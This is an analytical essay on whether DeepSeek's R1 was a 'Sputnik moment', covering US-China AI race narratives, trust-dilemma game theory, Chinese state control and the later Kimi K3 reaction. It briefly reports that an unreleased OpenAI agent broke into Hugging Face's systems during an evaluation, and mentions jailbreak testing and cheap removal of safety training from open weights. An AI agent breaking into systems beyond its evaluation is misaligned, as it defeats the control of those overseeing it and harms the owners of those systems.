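Safety researchers need advanced models to study, which gives them another reason to want fast progress. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still can't fix them, so access isn't the problem. This reply isn't entirely convincing, since researchers discovered many of those faults by studying the models. But they could do such work just as well under a rule requiring tests before release.

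### What safety tests found

Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out such information. He didn't think the models of early 2025 were really dangerous in this way, but thought models might become so later that year or the next. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

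Amodei was describing a competitor's product and gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was. CAISI's jailbreaking tests support his claim, since DeepSeek's models complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. But the tests measure how easily users can get around a model's refusals, not how much a criminal would learn from the answers.

Better refusals would have made DeepSeek's app safer but done less for the safety of its downloadable weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Anyone with R1's weights could try the same. For a model with dangerous knowledge, the decision to publish the weights therefore matters more than how well the model is trained to refuse. Amodei said a weak model isn't worrying whether or not its weights are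 public, and that he wouldn't want China to get a very powerful one, whether through theft or release.

Officials paid very little attention to any of this. Trump talked about costs and competition, and Hawley's bill dealt with trade and investment. The House committee's four main charges against DeepSeek concerned data, censorship, copying and chips. CAISI's evaluation was the main exception, but it came eight months after R1, and Lutnick used it to announce that American AI was dominant. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks to confront but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. That preference is reasonable, but it does not address whether anyone could control AGI.

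### The case for international limits

A few people took R1 as a reason to stop racing. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn’t be higher*, Leahy argued that R1 relied on engineering tricks that other teams could easily repeat, not on a deep scientific breakthrough. Any American advance would therefore reach other countries, including states such as North Korea, within months. Leahy also thought that whoever built AGI first would soon lose control of it. He concluded that governments should agree to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and monitor one another, as they do with chemical weapons.

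Tufekci's *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* started from the same fast diffusion but reached almost the opposite conclusion. She argued that containment was never possible, because the knowledge has already spread worldwide and some models fit on a USB stick. She also rejected the Sputnik comparison, because she thought America couldn't regain a dominance that depends on keeping the technology to itself. She wanted governments to prepare for AI that is already good enough to do harm, for example by making computer networks more secure.

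Tufekci is clearly right about models like R1, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Leahy's proposal is about much more powerful systems that don't exist yet, so both could be right. They disagree about whether governments could stop those systems when they couldn't stop R1.

A month before R1, Katzke and Futerman had made the most detailed case for such an agreement in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This assumption makes the race seem necessary, but they argue that it also makes the race extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The developer might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy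 at home.

They call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to. These made-up payoffs for one country show the difference:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

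A country that races while the other holds back scores 3, compared with 4 if both hold back, because winning the race brings dangers. If p is the chance that the other country will hold back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is better when p is above one half. An agreement with inspections could raise p, while a surprise from the other side would probably lower it.

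Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. R1 makes this a bit harder to believe. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and its work looked like any other company's. A superintelligence project would presumably need far more chips at first, which inspectors could look for. But if better methods cut the number needed fourfold each year, a project that took a million chips would need about 2,000 after four and a half years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its chip limits, or find something other than chips to count.

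Amodei was sceptical that the two governments would agree to much, but told ChinaTalk that they should still try. If treaties made things only 10% safer, he said, people should take the 10%. He thought that only compelling evidence of danger would persuade both countries to stop, and that anyone who wanted a pause should work on producing that evidence first.

Describing AI as a race may make agreement less likely. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

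## Was China racing, as the Soviet Union had been?

People who call R1 a Sputnik moment are comparing America in 2025 with America in 1957. They usually also compare China with the Soviet Union, which is a much weaker comparison.

### Sputnik and R1 side by side

| | Sputnik 1, 1957 | R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The Soviet state | A hedge fund's AI company |
| Openness | Secret rocket, secret designers | Public weights and methods |
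| Position against the rival | The first satellite of any country | About level with o1, behind OpenAI's upcoming o3 |
| Technology | Largely independent of the United States | American chips and a lot of American research |
| Military meaning | Its rocket could carry a nuclear warhead | A general tool with some military uses |
| Specialists' expectations | Both countries had announced satellites | Some expected a strong Chinese model, others didn't |

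The Soviet state planned and paid for its satellite, and it kept the name of its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, secret until he died in 1966. DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund, and its papers list their authors. But the Chinese state had helped create the conditions for such a company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how China's leaders came to see AI as a field where state direction could narrow the technological gap with the United States. State planning, heavy investment and very light regulation followed from 2017, when China accounted for 48% of the world's equity investment in AI. There is no public evidence, however, that the government commissioned R1.

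In a commentary for CSIS, Yasir Atalan gives openness as one reason R1 fell short of a true Sputnik moment. During the Cold War each side kept its technology almost entirely secret, while American and Chinese AI developers use each other's research, software and hardware. American programmers could download R1 on the day it came out, whereas American engineers in 1957 had no access to the Soviet rocket. Atalan also points out that the first satellite launch was a single demonstration, while AI developers keep overtaking one another.

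Malik makes the point about firsts most bluntly, writing that R1 was technically no advance on existing models. R1 certainly wasn't ahead of its American rivals, but Malik's claim goes too far, because researchers learned a lot from how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Malik also cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30% of the time and gave no answer 53% of the time, compared with 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. DeepSeek's rate of false claims was lower only because it answered so few questions. When it did answer, about 64% of its responses were false, compared with about 51% for the others.

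The military difference is probably the most important. Sputnik's rocket, the R-7, was an intercontinental missile, so the launch directly showed a way to attack the United States. R1 showed that a Chinese company could train a model to do contest mathematics, which armed forces can use only after someone builds a military application for it. Seeing R1 as an equal threat also requires believing that chatbots are a step towards AGI and that AGI would bring military dominance.

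The two events are most alike in who was surprised. In 1957 the public was far more shocked than the scientists, who knew that both countries were planning satellites. In 2025 people who had followed DeepSeek's work were less surprised than those who had reasoned from China's political system. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had thought Chinese models unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level because of censorship. That was a reasonable guess when a Chinese chatbot might restart the chat window in response to an awkward question. Urbanomic's *Apology for Western Theory of AI* suggests that observers in China may have wondered why so many Western AI-watchers were surprised at all.

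### The case for the comparison

Defenders of the comparison can accept all these differences because they use "Sputnik moment" to describe America's fear of falling behind, not the technology. Malik rejects the label but partly agrees with them, since he thinks it reflects "American neuroses" more than it describes DeepSeek.

The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment* defends the Sputnik comparison more than its headline suggests. Sebastien Laye, an economist and entrepreneur, accepts that the United States wasn't fundamentally lagging as it had been in 1957. He still treats the response to Sputnik as a blueprint, and ends by asking the country to embrace "this new Sputnik moment". He wants an "Apollo Program for AI", with public money for data centres and research, more energy, better training and protected laboratories. Many of these may be good ideas, but if America wasn't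 behind, they need a justification other than the events of 1957.

The defence fits the first few weeks, but it fits less well with what American leaders came to believe, which was mostly that they had a lead and might lose it. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America the world's AI leader and said China was second and "trailing substantially". In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country could not lose "the AI arms race".

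Burgum's phrase also shows that people usually do more than describe the American reaction. An arms race needs a second government trying to win it, and the alarm in Washington can't show whether there was one.

### Did Beijing coordinate the January releases?

Atalan noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January, and claimed that these matched or even beat o1 on important benchmarks. He wrote that the simultaneous releases were "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government".

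The only evidence he offered was the timing. Orchestration would explain the timing, but so would ordinary competition. Chinese offices close for about a week at the Lunar New Year, so teams try to finish their work beforehand, and a company that expects a rival to publish soon has reason to hurry. Many developers had also been working on the same problem since September, when OpenAI announced o1.

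Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that Beijing was coordinating releases before seeing a cluster like this one. If they think such a cluster had an 80% chance of happening with coordination and a 40% chance without it, they should raise their estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 18%. This is a modest increase that still leaves coordination unlikely.

Liang Wenfeng's attendance at a government symposium on 20 January, the day R1 came out, might also support Atalan. Officials there asked for opinions on policy. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes state television pictures of him looking young among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. Officials therefore knew about DeepSeek before most Americans did, but an invitation to comment on policy is very weak evidence that they chose R1's release date.

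Atalan's wording also blurs the difference between DeepSeek and the Chinese state. He writes that R1 showed how rapidly "Beijing can innovate", and treats DeepSeek's decision to publish the weights as a sign that Beijing understands AI competition. The Chinese government could presumably have stopped the release, but allowing it is not the same as planning it.

### One model, four audiences

Even if R1 wasn't a government demonstration, Chinese officials could have treated it as a victory in a race. Liu and Widder studied this by comparing how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after the release. They collected US government documents, articles from Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and discussions on Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They identified the dominant framing in each set and looked at how writers connected physical things to political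 stories, linking chips with national sovereignty, data centres with scale, and files of model weights with openness.

Accounts of the chips differed most between officials and the public. Both governments treated the chips as part of a national contest. American officials saw a leak in the export controls, while Xinhuanet described a failed attempt to "strangle" Chinese industry. Many users saw the chips as an engineering constraint or an investment. Engineers on Zhihu worried about depending on Nvidia's software, and Reddit users talked mainly about Nvidia's share price.

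Liu and Widder describe the case for scale as circular. Investors, electricity planners and the designers of export controls had all assumed that better AI requires ever more computing power. People fund data centres because of that belief, then point to the data centres as evidence for it. R1 seemed to break the circle, yet neither the American nor the Chinese government gave up on scale. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it even more urgent to produce energy and build faster. This could be a refusal to change course, as Liu and Widder imply, but there was also a sound argument for building more. If cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, a country needs more data centres, and chip sales since 2025 fit that view.

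Chinese state media also presented DeepSeek's open model as a success against the United States, although anyone there could download it. Xinhuanet said that Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from the open-source community to contributing to it, and in doing so had broken through a "technology blockade".

Liu and Widder call the general process "discursive-material articulation". People use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which others then cite as proof of the race. The idea draws on the historian Paul Edwards, who showed that Cold War computers were both machines and metaphors, and that each role influenced the other.

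They conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", but their evidence doesn't establish this. A comparison of texts can show how officials and enthusiasts used the idea of a race. A researcher would have to look at the Chinese government's plans, budgets and chips to find out whether it was racing. Reddit and Zhihu users are also a poor sample of either country's population.

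### Triumph at home, harmony abroad

Some Chinese officials and state media used competitive language. In February 2025 Xinhua called R1 an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead, with the United States following. MEMRI, an American organisation that translates foreign media, published remarks by Huang Kunming, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong province. Huang praised DeepSeek for "shaking up the American AI giants" and urged Guangdong to seize strategic high ground and win in emerging fields. He was largely urging Guangdong to outdo other provinces and move into more advanced industries, though his language sounds like that of a race.

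Intellectuals often saw a contest over how to organise AI. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* summarises an editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, whose editors called R1 a "historic event" because it showed that progress doesn't depend on enormous amounts of capital, gave schools, hospitals and factories a model they could run cheaply themselves, and made big companies rethink their reliance on money and intellectual property. The editors blamed right-wing investors in Silicon Valley for playing up the rivalry with China to protect their own interests. Jeffrey Ding, who runs ChinAI, found some of their comparisons "overly crude". The editors say little about DeepSeek's wealthy parent, a hedge fund, which is an unlikely backer for a socialist project.

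Wang (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, described R1 in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* as a mass education in AI for the Chinese public and a fright for American companies and investors. Wang thought it had cast doubt on America's technological monopoly and made AI a key bargaining chip between countries. An industry source told a reporter interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review that Americans think China is trying to unseat them, but that young people in China were simply inspired by new technology such as OpenAI's.

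The official message to foreigners had become much gentler by 2026. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), an English-language article from People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, rejects the Sputnik comparison as Cold War thinking. It prefers "DeepSeek Moment" and contrasts Soviet and American secrecy with a Chinese tradition of harmony and shared benefit. The article is right that publishing R1's weights was very different from keeping a rocket secret. But its claim that China develops technology for all humanity and not to outcompete rivals is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's boast that America was now following.

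So the race story wasn't entirely American. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that "US-associated actors" built almost all of a narrower story, in which China is racing to superintelligence and lasting world dominance. Xinhua and Huang were celebrating a successful product, and neither passage mentions AGI.

### The state moves in

The Chinese government became much more involved with DeepSeek after R1 succeeded. Liang met President Xi Jinping in February 2025. Nine months later, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reported that since the meeting, Liang had not appeared in public and the company had skipped nearly all the major technology conferences. Local governments started using DeepSeek's models, and companies built them into products from WeChat to air conditioners.

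Restrictions on DeepSeek's staff and investors soon followed. Osawa and Liu reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, citing three people familiar with the company, that its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that the government of Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent is based, was screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Decoder added that employees working on models had to hand in their passports, but that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule.

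By May 2026 similar travel limits had spread to other private companies, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers asked top engineers for their passports, saying the engineers might have access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web says company policy is hard to distinguish from government guidance, and links the limits to the Communist Party increasingly treating advanced AI as a strategic national asset.

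Liang's views on the rivalry also became sensitive. Fan and Li (2026) reported that in July DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second fundraising round, days after comments widely attributed to Liang about competition between American and Chinese AI had gone viral. As with the January releases, the timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

Most of this account rests on anonymous sources, but the reports are consistent. In January 2025 DeepSeek looked very little like a Soviet design bureau. It came to look slightly more like one afterwards, when the state paid it close attention and its researchers could no longer travel freely. Because these controls followed R1, they can't show that R1 came from a state programme. Something similar happened in 1957, when *Pravda* gave Sputnik a fairly modest report on the first day and a huge headline on the second, after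 its editors saw the foreign reaction.

### Was China trying to reach AGI first?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They say that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon and doubt that current methods can reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports, so they promote its use in ordinary businesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies are racing one another to AGI and using fear of Chinese AGI as a justification.

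Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument in a book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds that the strong version of the race story appears almost only in the West. He thinks AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into global dominance, but he argues that China's government wasn't acting on that belief.

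Chinese planning documents mostly suggest that China was not racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan resembles the Internet+ plan of 2015 and focuses on getting industries to use AI. Its urgent concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose AI", so it may suggest wide usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

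Xi's instructions are consistent with this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Politburo meeting in April 2025, three months after R1's release, at which Xi called for AI development that was self-reliant, orderly and strongly oriented towards applications.

The government's actions on chips may be better evidence than its written statements. A crash programme for AGI would probably need to pool a large share of the country's computing power, and Transformer finds no concerted effort to do so. Spending by Chinese developers also looks modest. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

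Transformer's article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author wrote a paper with him and based much of the article on it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion, though only about what China says and does in public. It also argues that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, which was more accurate in January 2025 than after Chinese engineers started handing in their passports.

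### The evidence on the other side

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but denies that this replaces the pursuit of AGI. It says China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI", and is following several routes at once:

- large models like DeepSeek's;
- AI that imitates the brain;
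- systems that connect brains to computers;
- "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with the physical world.

Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, using robots in factories is both a practical use of AI and research towards AGI, so a plan that never mentions AGI could still promote its development. CSET says China has already begun to combine practical use with AGI research across a whole city.

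Transformer uses similar views to support the opposite conclusion. It cites two other prominent scientists, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, who argue that true AGI must be embodied, as a sign that China isn't set on building ever larger language models as American companies are. Both conclusions can be right, because China may be seeking AGI without following the American approach or expecting to achieve it soon. If so, Americans who count only Chinese data centres could underestimate how serious China is, and those who think the Chinese government is running its own version of OpenAI are probably mistaken.

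Chinese companies are often more explicit than their government about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's parent set it up for that purpose, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the state-owned Bank of China has also promised 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics. In a debate that ChinaTalk staged between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, the believer argues that China's senior leaders have been fully committed to AI for at least a decade. But money for AI and robotics is not necessarily money for AGI, and Chinese companies, like those in California, may declare such ambitions partly as advertising.

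China's armed forces seem interested in AI too. The 2017 plan called for military and civilian researchers to share results, and the military has reportedly used DeepSeek's models. This is a legitimate reason for American concern, but it doesn't show a race to AGI, since an army can use AI for planning or medicine without expecting a superintelligence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also point to China's work on safety. Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025, and Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance that summer. These efforts show an interest in cooperation, but they are weak evidence that China was not racing, because OpenAI and Anthropic also work on safety while competing hard.

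A bigger problem is that China may be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Spreading AI through industry suits a country with many factories and plenty of factory data. If China is holding back because it lacks chips, its priorities could change once it had them. Supporters of export controls can therefore accept most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence and argue that it shows the controls are working.

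The answer also depends on what the race is for. China was clearly trying to become a world leader in AI, use it throughout its economy and depend less on American technology, as it had said since 2017. Some Chinese companies wanted AGI, but the public evidence does not show that the government was trying to dominate the United States by reaching AGI first, which is the race Chuck Schumer warned about in January 2025. A secret programme is possible, but one on the American model would be hard to hide because it would need a great many scarce chips.

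### How the story could make itself true

If Washington wrongly believed that China was racing, acting on that belief could start a race. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how. In the made-up payoffs for that dilemma, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1, where p is the chance that the rival will hold back, so racing is worth more when p is below one half.

Say Washington at first puts p, the probability that Beijing will hold back, at 0.6. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so Washington holds back. After a shock like R1, it lowers p to 0.4. Holding back is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so it races. Beijing sees this and races too, because it would score 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Washington's estimate of Chinese intentions may have been wrong at first, but by the end China is racing, and each country scores 1 instead of the 4 it would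 have scored if both had held back.

Belief in decisive AGI makes this much more likely. If Washington thinks being left behind would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, then holding back is worth 14p − 10 and is the better choice only when p is above about 0.92. Someone with this belief would want to race even if they thought China would probably hold back. Others in the same government may not share the belief, and Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that such disagreement could undermine both national strategies and international agreements. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers within each country had disagreed vastly about what the weapons could do.

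With the same numbers, if China is already racing, America scores less by holding back than by joining in, and far less if the −10 is right. Whether the American story is dangerous or prudent therefore depends on what China is actually doing.

Some of the process may already be visible. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, sees a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's response reinforce each other. It warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. The travel limits on Chinese engineers also fit the pattern, and Americans can now cite them as signs that China treats AI as a strategic weapon.

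It's hard to say how much of China's AI policy was a response to talk of a race. China's 2017 AI plan already described high-end chips as a national weakness, so its leaders wanted a domestic chip industry years before R1 or the American export controls of 2022. The five-year plan's brief mention of AGI might be a response to American talk about AGI, or just to progress in the technology.

Racing can also speed up a rival that was never trying to win. Lawfare argues that the race metaphor is misleading because AI competition has no finish line and knowledge spreads so easily that a leader often helps its competitors advance. For example, DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 within months, then published a method that American companies could use.

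The space race offers a precedent for one country drawing another into a race. In 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing people on the Moon, but the Soviet leadership didn't approve its own landing programme until 1964.

Nothing so definite has happened with AGI, and the two governments are at least talking. Xi visited Trump in Washington in September 2026. The two were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November, and Liu and Widder expected them to continue a dialogue there about what the White House now calls "superintelligence".

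## Did later Chinese models set off the same reaction?

Two Chinese releases in 2026 partly test whether the reaction to R1 would recur. DeepSeek released V4 in April, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July. Both are open-weight models from companies working under American chip controls. K3 caused alarm within a day, while V4 seems to have caused much less.

### DeepSeek V4 and the cable

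Like R1, V4 came from DeepSeek and was cheap compared with similar American models. But CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, which is roughly where Chinese models had been for some time. People who followed AI already expected DeepSeek to make good, cheap models, so V4 gave them little reason to change their minds. Three months later, journalists compared K3 with DeepSeek's January 2025 release rather than with V4. This suggests that V4 hadn't made much of an impression, though it is only indirect evidence.

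Washington was already focused on DeepSeek for another reason, distillation. On 24 April, 12 weeks before K3 came out, Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that the State Department had ordered a worldwide effort to publicise what it called widespread theft from American AI laboratories by Chinese companies. In a cable to its diplomats, the department said it wanted to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, the cable also named the Chinese developers Moonshot and MiniMax.

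The Slop, a small news site, reports that DeepSeek unveiled its new model on the day of the cable. The coincidence probably means little, because the campaign had been building since February, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the memo among the frictions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the distillation debate let the United States carry a domestic policy agenda into its diplomacy, and Washington is likely to aim later controls and sanctions more directly at models and algorithms.

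### Another "DeepSeek moment"

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reported that Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that it promised to release the weights by 27 July. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index. It also topped the evaluation platform Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 might be the biggest release of the year.

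The comparison with DeepSeek appeared the next day, when O'Brien (2026) likened the hype to the panic of early 2025 in an Associated Press story, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst quoted in the story, called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after DeepSeek's release. By 21 July, the South China Morning Post had published an article by Liu (2026) headlined *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* A week later, a CNA commentary, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), revived Andreessen's term.

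R1 got its label six days after its release, while K3 got one after a day, presumably because R1 had already supplied a well-known one. The comparison had also become more ambiguous. Andreessen's Sputnik post implied a danger that called for a response, but Moorhead mentioned DeepSeek to suggest that people were about to repeat a mistake.

Some of the arguments came back almost unchanged. O'Brien thought it was probably no coincidence that K3 appeared shortly before Xi Jinping opened China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Atalan had made the same argument about the cluster of releases before the Lunar New Year in 2025. Commercial motives explain K3's timing just as well, since Moonshot had a stand at the conference and could expect a lot of attention there.

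The American reactions were also familiar. David Sacks said Kimi K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation, much as he had after R1 (Constantin, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, 17 July 2026). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, questioned the $1 trillion that American companies were spending on AI infrastructure and asked for a congressional investigation.

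Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) made the most alarming claim, that K3 could narrow China's gap with the United States to "weeks". K3 was clearly a big step forward, but R1's scores had also made the gap look smaller than it probably was, and early public rankings tend to show a new model at its best.

### Proposals for a ban

Four days after K3's release, Axios reported that the administration was again considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of that report, describes a mixture of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings. Guancha, a Chinese news site, gives a fuller summary that includes several earlier attempts:

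- In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cybersecurity office considered issuing warnings about the laboratories.
- The White House considered an order letting companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for data leaks.
- In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers over supply chains. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped them.

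K3 therefore revived ideas that already existed. Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House advisers most favourable to open competition, had also left, which removed an obstacle. One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months a leading AI laboratory or its allies suggested a ban on open models to the government. If that's right, some of the pressure came from companies that would gain customers from a ban. Sacks wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly by revenue.

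A ban would be hard to enforce. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that anyone can download open weights. The CNA commentary adds that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while leaving the models available to everyone else, including attackers. As an example of defenders using a Chinese model, it cites Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 in its response after an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems during an evaluation in July.

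In the same week, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 23 July 2026). On 24 July, an AFP story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026), reported that officials were naming Anthropic's most powerful model as the source.

Critics had made both accusations against DeepSeek within days of R1's release, but news coverage in January 2025 focused mostly on cost. K3 wasn't especially cheap to use, so the argument about cost was weaker this time. If Moonshot needed Claude and smuggled chips to build K3, its success is evidence of poor enforcement, and the United States may still be well ahead in research.

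### From copying to dependence

Around the end of July, two House committees asked the food delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models (IANS, *American company faces China AI scrutiny*, 1 August 2026). The request came two weeks after K3 but may not have been a response to it, because the committees had begun their joint inquiry in April. According to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, the committees' letter cited a post by one of DoorDash's founders. Chinese experts quoted in the article called the request politically driven.

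The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published their findings on 20 November (Select Committee on the CCP, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) keeps the accusation of copying but gives more space to American companies' dependence on Chinese models. The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread among small American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

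This warning is quite different from the one Sputnik prompted. Americans in 1957 feared something the Soviet Union had and they lacked, while Moolenaar and Garbarino feared something American companies had already installed, and their argument didn't depend on AGI.

Their best evidence is how widely companies use these models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, and the total could be as little as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

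The comparison with Huawei exaggerates the problem in some ways. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version even if relations with China collapse. It could lose access to the next version, though, and the chairmen's argument is stronger on this point. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

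They also warn about cyberattacks. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in such areas. But five months is only slightly less than six, and within the range Britain's AI Security Institute had already found. The more worrying difference is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

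The chairmen's first recommendation is to build American open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Rampell had argued for open American models after R1, mainly as a reason for light regulation. By late 2026, two of China's fiercest critics in Congress also wanted open American models, as a defence.

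### R1 and K3 compared

| | R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the famous comparison | 6 days, to Sputnik | 1 day, to DeepSeek |
| First main worry | Cheap training and wasted chips | A shrinking lead, then copying |
| Early tone from the White House | Trump called it "positive" and a "wake-up call" | Officials alleged theft within about a week |
| Main proposals | Tighter chip controls, a ban on federal purchases | Limits on American use of Chinese models |
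| Result | A licence requirement for the H20 within 12 weeks, though the government agreed in July to grant licences | No general ban after four months |

Investors also reacted differently, selling shares in chipmakers after R1 and in rival AI developers after K3. The political reaction to K3 was faster and more hostile, but it had led to less change by late November. The Megaspeed scandal was a more immediate cause of that month's tighter chip rule.

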